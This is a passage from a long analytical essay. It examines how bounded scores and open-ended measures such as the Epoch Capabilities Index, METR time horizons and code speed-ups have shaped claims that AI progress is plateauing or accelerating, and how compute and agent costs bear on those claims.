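The ceilings of the benchmarks also limit the index. The formula reaches a score of 100% only when C is infinite, so the scores alone could not give a finite value to a model that answered every question on every benchmark correctly. Faulty questions lower the ceiling. If they limit a perfect model to 95%, the formula places it 2.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, the same value it would give a model that missed 5% of the questions through lack of ability.

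The index has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024. Epoch estimates the rise at 14 points a year, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI measured a rise of 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on its own version of the index.

Anthropic also has an internal version, which METR used as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't easily judge these points because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration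 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The shape of the curve also depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. He argues that this reading no longer works once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

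### Speed-ups

Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. The speed-up is the original running time divided by the new one, and it rose from about 3 times to about 52 times over successive Claude models. The definition sets no maximum. But every program needs some minimum time to do its work, and that sets a ceiling:

highest speed-up = original time / shortest possible time

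At a 52-fold speedup, the program runs in 1.9% of its original time. If the shortest possible time is 1% of the original, the speedup cannot exceed 100-fold, and a future model could not double the current result. If it is 0.1%, the ceiling is 1,000-fold. Nobody knows the shortest possible time, so the remaining room for improvement is also unknown. The share of running time removed is the bounded version of the same measure. It rose from 67% to 98% and can rise only two more points.

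A speed-up also depends on how good the original program was. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 the volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, a 33-fold speed-up. METR asked six AI models to continue from record number 78, which was already highly tuned. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

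A model's speed-up is comparable only with results from the same starting program. The speed-ups of 1.5% and 52 times had different starting points. For the 1.5% result, most of the easy savings had been made before the agents began, and the volunteers needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1%.

METR used the speedrun to introduce another open-ended measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the cheaper choice. METR's estimates ran from $0 to $3,300, assuming that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. METR let agents spend at most $10,000 per run. If an agent beat people at every budget up to that limit, METR could conclude only that its expenditure horizon was above $10,000.

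### A straight line or an exponential?

The ECI rises linearly and the time horizon rises exponentially, so progress looks steady on one chart and explosive on the other. Critics of both measures argue that the charts show nearly the same thing on different axes, and that neither axis measures capability in equal units.

The raw score behind the horizon is the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. The horizon grows almost exponentially with this score, doubling about every six percentage points. This is mostly because of how task lengths are distributed in the suite. The tasks range from one second to 16 hours, which is nearly 16 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks, so a model that could handle tasks twice as long would gain about six points. If the score rises by the same amount every year, the horizon therefore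 multiplies by the same factor every year.

The ECI and the horizon are related in the same way. Naam reports that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is close to the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot. With this conversion, the linear ECI trend and the exponential horizon trend can each be derived from the other.

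To tell which shape is the true one, researchers would need an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount of difference everywhere. Hours don't seem to be such a scale for AI capability. The 50% horizon had reached 4.9 hours by Opus 4.5, and it rose by another 7.1 hours with Opus 4.6. If every hour were an equal step in capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing. This is hard to believe, even with the wide margins of error, and an exponential trend will keep producing such results.

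Counting doublings instead of hours avoids that conclusion, but doublings aren't clearly equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

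The exponential may arise because the time a person needs for a task seems to multiply with each step in difficulty. A mathematics student might need weeks for an exam question that a specialist answers in an hour, but few people would call the specialist a hundred times more capable. If human time does multiply this way, steady gains in an AI system's ability will appear as exponential growth when measured in hours of human work.

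A weakness of the ECI is that its points get their size from the logistic function, which counts a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. The logistic function is a standard choice, not a finding about AI, and other S-shaped functions could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. The effect is probably small for most pairs of models, but it matters more for claims about acceleration, which depend on comparing one stretch of the scale with another.

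#### The speed-up of 2024

Both measures seem to show progress accelerating in 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* treats the ECI's acceleration as support for the horizon's. The critics reply that the same distortion may affect both. Models that reason in writing arrived around 2024, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics and coding, which these models do best. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Near the middle of a benchmark's score range, the formula gives a score gain of α/4 for each unit of capability, so the same pace of progress produces gains 50% larger on a benchmark with an α of 1.5 than on one with an α of 1. The ECI estimates α for each benchmark, which should correct for this difference, but only if the logistic function fits every benchmark. METR's suite has a similar change in its tests, between its very short tasks and its longer ones.

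Fithian's flat stretch might also explain part of the speed-up, since leading models had to pass through it before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes in early 2025. But it can't explain the growth from 59 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months, all on the part of the scale where Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily. Even the low end of Opus 4.6's interval gives a doubling about every five months, faster than the seven months that METR first estimated. The critics have shown only that a shared distortion could have produced the acceleration.

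#### Replies

Epoch sensibly accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with its index. It still treats the index as linear in capability, and a change in its slope as a real change in the pace of progress. This assumes that every one-point increase represents the same gain in capability, which is disputed.

METR says that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of a professional's work or automate a job, and that horizons in different fields may differ by several orders of magnitude. It defends the exponential trend because an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That is a good reason to describe growth in the horizon as exponential, but it has no bearing on whether capability is growing exponentially.

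A milder criticism of benchmarks doesn't apply to the time horizon. The criticism is that most benchmarks are mixed sets of questions, and the designer's choice of questions stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. If 60 similar problems all depend on one missing skill, the score of a model that learns the skill will jump by 60 problems at once. The time horizon at least estimates a quantity that exists outside the test. This helps someone decide which tasks to give to an agent, but it doesn't show whether AI progress in general is speeding up, because that question is about capability rather than hours.

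Some readers of these criticisms answer that careful measurement has worked in complicated subjects before. One proposal is to rate every test question in advance for how much of each ability it demands, as designers of intelligence tests try to do. Temperature is the most encouraging precedent. Mercury and alcohol both expand somewhat unevenly as they warm, but in different ways, so early thermometers that agreed at two fixed points disagreed in between, and comparing them could not show which was right. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, solved this by defining the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other, whatever substance the engine uses. He could do this because he had Carnot's theory of heat engines, but nobody has a comparable theory of capability.

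Some comparisons don't need an evenly spaced scale. If one company's best model goes from 150 to 160 on the ECI in a year and another company's does so in six months, the second company covered the same stretch faster. METR's figure of 1.9 compares different stretches of the scale, because Anthropic's index was lower before October 2025 than after it. If points are easier to gain higher on the scale, the index could rise faster without any acceleration in the underlying progress.

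Another solution is to measure value instead of capability. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Both measures are bounded, since nobody can give up more than 100%. Spending, by contrast, is open-ended. The median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, up 62% from September. Dollars are a clear unit, but this figure measures what the company put in, and the researchers might have got less out of each extra dollar.

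### The measures so far

The last column gives a measure of the same performance, or a closely related one, on the other kind of scale.

| Measure | Kind | Source of the ceiling or floor | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model loss | Bounded, with a floor | The entropy of the text | Number of times the reducible loss has halved |
| E/L, the lowest possible loss divided by the actual loss | Efficiency ratio | Definition: 100% | Number of times the reducible loss has halved |
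| Accuracy per step | Bounded | Definition: 100% | Steps completed at 50% overall success; nines |
| Share of errors repaired | Bounded | Definition: 100% | Average number of steps between unrepaired errors |
| Ordinary benchmark score | Bounded | Definition: 100%, or less if questions are faulty | Capability index |
| ARC-AGI-3 score | Bounded | Definition: 100%, through caps on each game | Human's actions divided by the AI system's, without caps, though the shortest solution still limits it |
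| GDPval win-or-tie rate | Bounded | Definition: 100%, or less if graders make mistakes | Bradley–Terry strength or Elo rating |
| Remote Labor Index automation rate | Bounded | Definition: 100% | Total value of projects completed |
| Share of code or research done by AI | Bounded | Definition: 100% | Total amount of work done by AI |
| Rate of misbehaviour | Bounded, with a floor | Definition: 0% | Expected harm |
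| Elo rating | Open-ended | Task: perfect play, with draws shrinking the gaps below it; for language models, what voters can judge | Win rate |
| Time horizon | Open-ended | Instrument: the longest tasks in the suite | Share of the suite's tasks completed |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Open-ended | Instrument: the hardest benchmarks, and their faulty questions | Score on each benchmark |
| Training-code speed-up | Open-ended | Task: the shortest possible running time | Share of running time removed |
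| Expenditure horizon | Open-ended | Instrument: the largest budget tested | Share of the human cost saved |
| Spending on agents | Open-ended | The world: the company's budget | Share of staff or computing power that researchers would give up |

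## How have the two kinds been confused in claims about an AI plateau?

The best score on ImageNet, a test of whether software can name what is in a photograph, was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of that year. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (April 2023) reported the ImageNet figure, along with minimal progress on most of the 50 or so benchmarks that Stanford's AI Index team had examined. Vanessa Parli, a member of the index's steering committee, concluded that researchers probably needed new tests. Later commentators have sometimes concluded instead that AI itself was slowing down. But some of the best-known claims of a plateau never relied on test scores, so pointing out that a benchmark has a ceiling doesn't answer them.

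### The "wall" of late 2024

Late in 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's expectations. The Information reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026) recounts both reports. It also cites Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text.

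Outsiders couldn't check these claims because the expectations were internal, but the argument about the supply of text had public numbers behind it. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens at the same ratio. News Anyway gives estimates of 10 to 50 trillion tokens for all the good public text on the internet. A model ten times larger would need 200 trillion, four times the highest estimate. This is a limit on an input to training, so it would apply even if every benchmark score were at 30%.

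OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By then it had also released o1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that o1 could complete tasks that take a programmer 40 minutes, while GPT-4 could complete tasks that take 4 minutes. Sutskever may well have been right about pre-training, and he expected new discoveries to take over from scaling. Concluding from his remarks that AI had stopped improving was the same mistake as expecting solar power to stop growing once silicon cells neared their efficiency limit.

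The dispute over supplies of data and computing power continues, and neither side's case depends on a benchmark near its ceiling. In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts convened by Stanford's AI100 project said that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the largest models was too expensive. The panel thinks that further progress will come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Five days earlier, METR had published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though METR had no confidence in that conclusion.

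### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore calls the launch disappointing. He says GPT-5 made only marginal benchmark gains over the previous model, and that many fans found it worse to talk to.

On some tests, a large gain was impossible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, while o3, released less than four months earlier, had scored 88.9%. The gain was 5.7 points out of a possible 11.1, which means GPT-5 roughly halved the share of problems that o3 got wrong.

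The open-ended measure showed no slowdown. On METR's task suite at the time, o3 had a 50% time horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had 138 minutes. That is a doubling about every seven months, the same pace METR had found for the whole period since 2019. On the larger suite METR introduced in January 2026, the same two models have horizons of 121 and 214 minutes, a doubling about every four and a half months. The margins of error are too wide to establish a pace from two models. But OpenAI's version of the capability index also rose slightly faster after August 2025 than the rate Epoch estimated for the whole period since late 2024.

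Frequent releases made the improvement in GPT-5 look smaller. A company that releases a model every four months will show smaller gains per release than one that releases every two years, even if both improve equally fast. The name GPT-5 suggested a comparison with GPT-4, whose horizon was about 3.5 minutes on the larger suite, roughly a sixtieth of GPT-5's. Critics who instead compared GPT-5 with o3 were measuring progress over a few months.

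Other doubts raised around that time had nothing to do with saturated tests. Marcus told The New Yorker, as quoted in interez.sk's *Čaká ju koniec?*, that he didn't hear many companies calling the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, even though the newer ones scored far better on benchmarks. Since he accepts that scores had risen, even higher scores can't refute his claim. The AI100 panel gave his view some support over a year later, when it said that AI's economic impact was not yet visible in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. That could also reflect high costs or slow adoption, so it doesn't show that the models had stopped improving.

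The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned of a "clear possibility" that AI developers would hit a wall, meaning an unforeseen difficulty, but he thought this unlikely and expected advances to continue. Landymore reports that Google's Gemini 3 restored some faith in the industry that November.

### S-curves drawn through percentages

In March 2026, the essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticised four charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School. Mollick had fitted exponential curves to scores on GPQA Diamond (expert-written science questions), GDPval, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) and Pencil Puzzle Bench (logic puzzles). All four scores run from 0 to 100%.

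The essay is right that an exponential cannot describe such scores for long. Mollick's GPQA curve had already reached 100% at the end of 2025, and his chart shows it as flat after that. His GDPval curve stood at 87% on March 5 and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% around April 21. It would have reached 110% by the summer, but AI systems cannot win or tie more than 100% of their comparisons with human professionals. Mollick had conceded on X that the improvement was "technically" logistic, but he left this out of his article.

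The essay then cites GPQA scores, which had risen from about 12% to about 94%, as evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement in AI over time". This does not follow, because only 6 points remained above 94%, so the yearly gains had to shrink no matter how fast the models improved.

The essay checks whether GPQA's ceiling might be misleading by looking at three other charts, but those scores have the same ceiling. It calls their S-shape unsurprising because all four tests are scored from 0 to 100%. If the scale alone would produce that shape, the shape can't show that the technology is slowing. The charts support neither Mollick's exponential nor a plateau.

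Its treatment of GDPval shows how a bounded score can make steady or even accelerating improvement look like a slowdown. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scored about 71%, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) scored 83%. The essay calls this decelerating improvement because the 12-point gain was the smallest between successive models on the chart. Yet the odds of a win or tie doubled in those three months, from about 2.4:1 to 4.9:1.

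Humanity's Last Exam is the essay's best evidence, because no model on Mollick's chart had reached 40%, so the ceiling was still far away. According to the essay, a straight line would fit those scores about as well as an exponential. That is a fair objection to a claim of acceleration, though the chart has only nine points. But a straight line isn't a sign of slowing. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a model that improved at a constant pace would produce a nearly straight line there.

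#### A test that can show no further progress

In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems. The best AI score at the time was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. Part of the rise may reflect the corrections.

The Tier 4 score rose by more than 90 points in 14 months, but it can rise by at most 2.4 more, which is about one problem. A chart of the score would therefore look almost flat from now on, even if new models solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

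#### The opposite error

Rising percentages have also led people to claim too much. The investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, from Banyan Hill, quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index as concluding that AI capability "is not plateauing. It is accelerating". As evidence, it cites a benchmark of software problems on which the best score rose from about 60% to nearly 100% in a year, and cybersecurity tests on which agents improved from 15% to 93%.

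Such large gains are good evidence against a plateau during that year. They don't show acceleration, which would require comparing the year's improvement with the previous year's on a scale that the ceiling doesn't distort. The same software benchmark can gain almost nothing the following year, and anyone who took its earlier rise as proof of acceleration would then have to conclude that AI had stalled.

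### A ceiling fitted to the time horizon

The claims based on GPQA mistook a real ceiling in the test for a slowdown in the technology. In *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani instead fitted a curve with a ceiling to METR's time horizon, whose definition sets no ceiling. METR had argued that if growth in the horizon followed an S-curve, the turning point would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues found that their curve had already passed its turning point, on 6 June 2025.

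A logistic curve has the form:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, t is the date, L is the ceiling and k sets how fast the curve rises. The date t₀ is the inflection, when growth in minutes per month is fastest. At that date the exponent is zero, so h is half the ceiling, L/2.

On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. A curve that fits these models must pass through about 100 minutes in early June, so its implied ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. In the month Ge and colleagues published, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, about 3.6 times that ceiling.

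The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had changed its task suite in January. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase among the models METR remeasured. Raising the ceiling by 55% as well gives about 5 hours and 10 minutes, still less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

The Opus 4.6 figure is uncertain. METR's estimate falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes if it leaves out publicly available tasks, and fitting other reasonable curves lowers the original estimate by up to 35%. Lee warns that the apparent acceleration at Opus 4.6 could be a statistical artefact. But even the low end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, is slightly above the adjusted ceiling.

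A measurement on the old suite had already cast doubt on the curve. In December 2025, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Ge and colleagues did not include. The estimate's interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it couldn't rule out a 200-minute ceiling by itself, but including it would have pulled the fitted curve upward.

#### How well did the curves fit?

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and measured horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself and judged both curves by errors in minutes. This gives recent models much more weight because their horizons are longer. A 20% error for GPT-5, at 138 minutes, counts about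 650 times as much as a 20% error for an early version of GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes.

Their curves also had more adjustable parameters than METR's, and they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it. A more flexible curve tends to do better on such a test whether or not it predicts the future, so a lower error is weak evidence for an S-curve.

#### What did they claim?

Ge and colleagues say they were trying to show how fragile the forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast, so they can't be faulted for a failed prediction. However, they also concluded that AI capabilities were "plateauing or possibly linear", and the version of the paper accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has that claim about the present in its title. The claim that there was an inflection in June 2025 is about the past, and it can be wrong even if it wasn't meant as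 a forecast.

Their point that forecasts are fragile holds up better than their curve. Doubling every 196 days, METR's long-run pace, would have raised the horizon from GPT-5's 214 minutes to just under 7 hours by the time Opus 4.6 appeared six months later. Doubling every 89 days, the faster pace since 2024, would have raised it to nearly 15 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours lies between the two, which is consistent with exponential growth, but the two exponential forecasts differed by a factor of more than two after only half a year.

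Forecasters who expected exponential growth also made mistakes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra describes predicting in January 2026 that the longest horizon at year's end would be about 24 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the leading models had a horizon of about a working week on METR's new suite, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite makes exact comparison difficult, but a 40-hour week is 12 times the ceiling that the S-curve implied.

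#### The model with two components

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model, in which AI capability is the product of two components. *Base capability* comes from larger AI models and more training data, and *reasoning capability* comes from later training that teaches the AI to work through problems. Each component follows its own S-curve. When base capability flattens, reasoning capability can keep the product growing for a while, so total capability can look exponential even though both components have ceilings.

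They prove that if the S-curves in any such product reach their midpoints one after another, far enough apart, then by the last curve's midpoint the product is at least a quarter of its maximum, so it can double at most twice more.

The claim of a plateau therefore depends on whether reasoning is the last component. If developers find a third component, the ceiling rises, as it did when solar researchers put a second material on top of silicon. Ge and colleagues say that other factors also matter and that much more work is needed to validate the assumption that the components multiply.

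Opus 4.6 tests the two-component model less directly than it tests the single S-curve, because the two-component model puts the inflection in the near future rather than the past. METR's horizon is a single number for each AI model, so it can't show whether two hidden components multiply. Continued doubling through November makes a very early inflection less likely, but researchers would need to measure base and reasoning capability separately to test the two-component model properly.

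### Why early data rarely fix a ceiling

The gap between a logistic curve and the exponential it resembles early on depends on how close the curve is to its ceiling. If E is the value that the exponential would have reached by the same date, the logistic value is:

h = E / (1 + E/L)

Rearranging this gives a simple rule:

(E − h) / E = h / L

The left side is the fraction by which the curve has fallen below the exponential, and the right side is the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. A curve at 5% of its ceiling is therefore only 5% below the exponential, and a curve at half its ceiling is 50% below. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement could hardly reveal the difference before the halfway point. Measuring more models helps only if their errors are independent, but METR tests them all on largely the same tasks.

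Three of METR's measurements from 2025 show how unstable a fitted ceiling can be. OpenAI released o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about three and a half months apart, and their horizons on the original suite were 94, 138 and 173 minutes. Exactly one logistic curve passes through three evenly spaced points like these, and its ceiling is about 214 minutes. The table shows how that ceiling changes with the last measurement.

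| Third horizon | Ceiling of the logistic curve |
|---|---|
| 173 minutes (as measured) | 3.6 hours |
| 190 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| 200 minutes | 28 hours |
| 203 minutes or more | None |

A 10% change in one measurement nearly doubles the ceiling, and a change of about 17% removes it. METR's interval for that model ran from 81 to 411 minutes. If the third value is instead the 289 minutes of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month, growth is speeding up and there is no ceiling. Ge and colleagues used many more models, but their method gave the most weight to the same few top models.

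Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives older examples of people who predicted a levelling-off too early. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected annual solar installations to stop growing, and United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten. Some open-ended measures do flatten. The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres per hour for decades because governments had too little reason to pay for anything faster. An engineer could have predicted that limit from the engines and budgets, but not from the early part of the speed curve.

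Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who know nothing about a trend's causes should assume it will last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, the median forecast in 2026 is another seven years, and the chance that it ends within two is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. But someone who thinks the current trend began with reasoning models in 2024 gets 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. The rule is useful for answering anyone who is certain that the end is near, but it is too sensitive to the starting date to serve as a forecast.

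### When a flat score is real evidence

A bounded score can reveal a plateau if it stops rising far below its ceiling. Suppose models triple their odds of a right answer every year. In one year, a score of 40% would rise to 67%, one of 90% to 96%, and one of 97% to 99%. A yearly gain of 2 points therefore matches this pace at 97%, but at 40% it would mean the odds had risen by only 9% instead of 200%.

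A flat score on one test is not enough to show a plateau in AI, even if the score is far below the test's ceiling. Language models did poorly on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for years, until models that could reason did well on them. A missing skill, a faulty set of questions or a tight limit on computing time can hold back one score while others rise. If scores on many unrelated tests stopped rising at the same time, at levels such as 30%, 50% and 70%, a problem with the tests would be a much less likely explanation.

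Enough tests remain unsaturated to make this check. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software, but only 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of its researchers' tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks in launching runs, and 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models. If the next few models raised none of the low scores, that would be a serious sign of a plateau.

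Scores could also miss improvements in speed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. If the two scores had been equal, they would not have shown that Astra did the work in little more than half the time.

Researchers can combine tests to reduce the effect of any one ceiling. Epoch AI built a single mathematics index from questions in several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and adjusted for each question's difficulty. The index can compare new models as long as some questions are still hard for them. Now that the top model has solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4, Epoch needs harder questions before a flat line at the top of the index could be evidence of a plateau.

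When an open-ended measure slows down, a built-in ceiling can't be the cause. Naam put OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research work at only 16 minutes, which left plenty of room to grow, yet he finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. This slowdown is better evidence of slow progress than any S-curve drawn through GPQA, although it covers only a few months at one company.

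## Can an open-ended measure keep rising while returns diminish?

Returns diminish when each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before, but total output can still keep rising. Suppose a company's output grows with the square root of its spending. If it quadruples its spending every year, its output doubles every year, and a chart of output shows steady exponential growth. But the cost per unit also doubles every year, and output stops growing as soon as the budget does. Detecting the diminishing returns requires comparing output with spending.

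### Where training compute comes from

Training compute splits into factors in the same way as an engine's output:

training compute = spending × peak computation per dollar × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' top speed that goes into training the model. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or recover from failures. Utilisation is an efficiency ratio and can't exceed 100%.

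For example, $100 million at $2 per chip-hour buys 50 million chip-hours. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, the maximum is 1.8 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, the training run performs 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

Utilisation of 40% is typical. GPT-3 reached about 21% in 2020, Google's PaLM about 46% in 2022, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 about 40% in 2024. That Llama model used about 15 times as much training compute as PaLM, despite slightly lower utilisation. Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would multiply training compute by 2.5. The training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, a rate that produces the same gain in about seven months.

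Most of the growth in training compute came from spending. The cost of the largest training runs rose about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year over the same period and every doubling counts equally, spending accounted for nearly three-fifths of the growth. Hardware price-performance improves by about 30% a year, according to an estimate used in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), and accounted for a little under a fifth.

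That leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year. Utilisation can't supply that for long, because at that rate it would rise from 40% to 100% in two and a half years. Much of the rest probably came from less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second. Without such extra gains, more than four-fifths of any further 4.5-fold growth would have to come from spending.

Spending has no ceiling by definition, but the size of the world economy limits it in practice. If the cost of a training run started at $1 billion and tripled every year, it would reach $100 billion in just over four years and exceed the world's annual output in less than eleven.

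If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but continue, because algorithms improve too. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the algorithmic gain in running models at about threefold a year, close to the rate for training them. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so with a threefold algorithmic gain, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If developers froze their budgets, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 3.9 a year. By the Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss requires about 100 times as much compute. Effective compute would grow that much in about 21 months at the faster rate and in nearly three and a half years at the slower one.

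### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR's time horizon can grow because models get better or because somebody pays to run them for longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to find out how much of the growth came from spending. He used this measure:

hourly cost = cost of running the agent on a task / time the task takes a person

An agent that spends $26 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $13 per human hour, however fast it works. If horizons and total costs both triple every year, the hourly cost doesn't change. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people even as the horizons on METR's chart keep rising.

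Ord couldn't use METR's total spending to answer the question, because METR looks for the best result a model can achieve. It therefore keeps paying for computation after the result has stopped improving, and overshoots by more for some models than others. Ord worked instead from a METR chart that plots each model's horizon against its cost, with both axes logarithmic. On such a chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight diagonal line. The cheapest line that touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the point where they touch the *sweet spot*. Returns diminish past that point. He puts the *saturation point* where a 10% increase in cost adds only 1% to the horizon, and admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

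The human engineers on the chart cost at least $120 an hour, and the rate changes little with the length of the task. At their sweet spots, o3 costs $40 an hour, while Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour. The models cost much more per hour on longer tasks. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much, $240 instead of about $10. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 costs $350 an hour and fails half the time.

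Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that unsustainable spending has driven part of METR's trend. The evidence for change over time seems weaker than moderate, because he plotted cost against horizon instead of release date. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the same lowest hourly cost but a longer horizon. The OpenAI figures may also be several times too high, because METR apparently estimated them from an older model's costs. Ord mentions both problems and hopes METR will do a fuller analysis.

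#### Replies to Ord

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a higher AI cost may only reflect a longer task, since people also cost more on longer tasks. Rising costs are worrying when they grow as a share of what a person would charge. But Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, because $13 an hour is 11% of the engineers' rate however long the task takes. The real disagreement is about 2025, when Redwood suspects that new models mostly completed longer tasks at about the same share of human cost. Redwood makes clear that its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but can't show what happened.

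Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord compared only models that were among the best at release, so his analysis leaves out how much cheaper the same work becomes later. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year.

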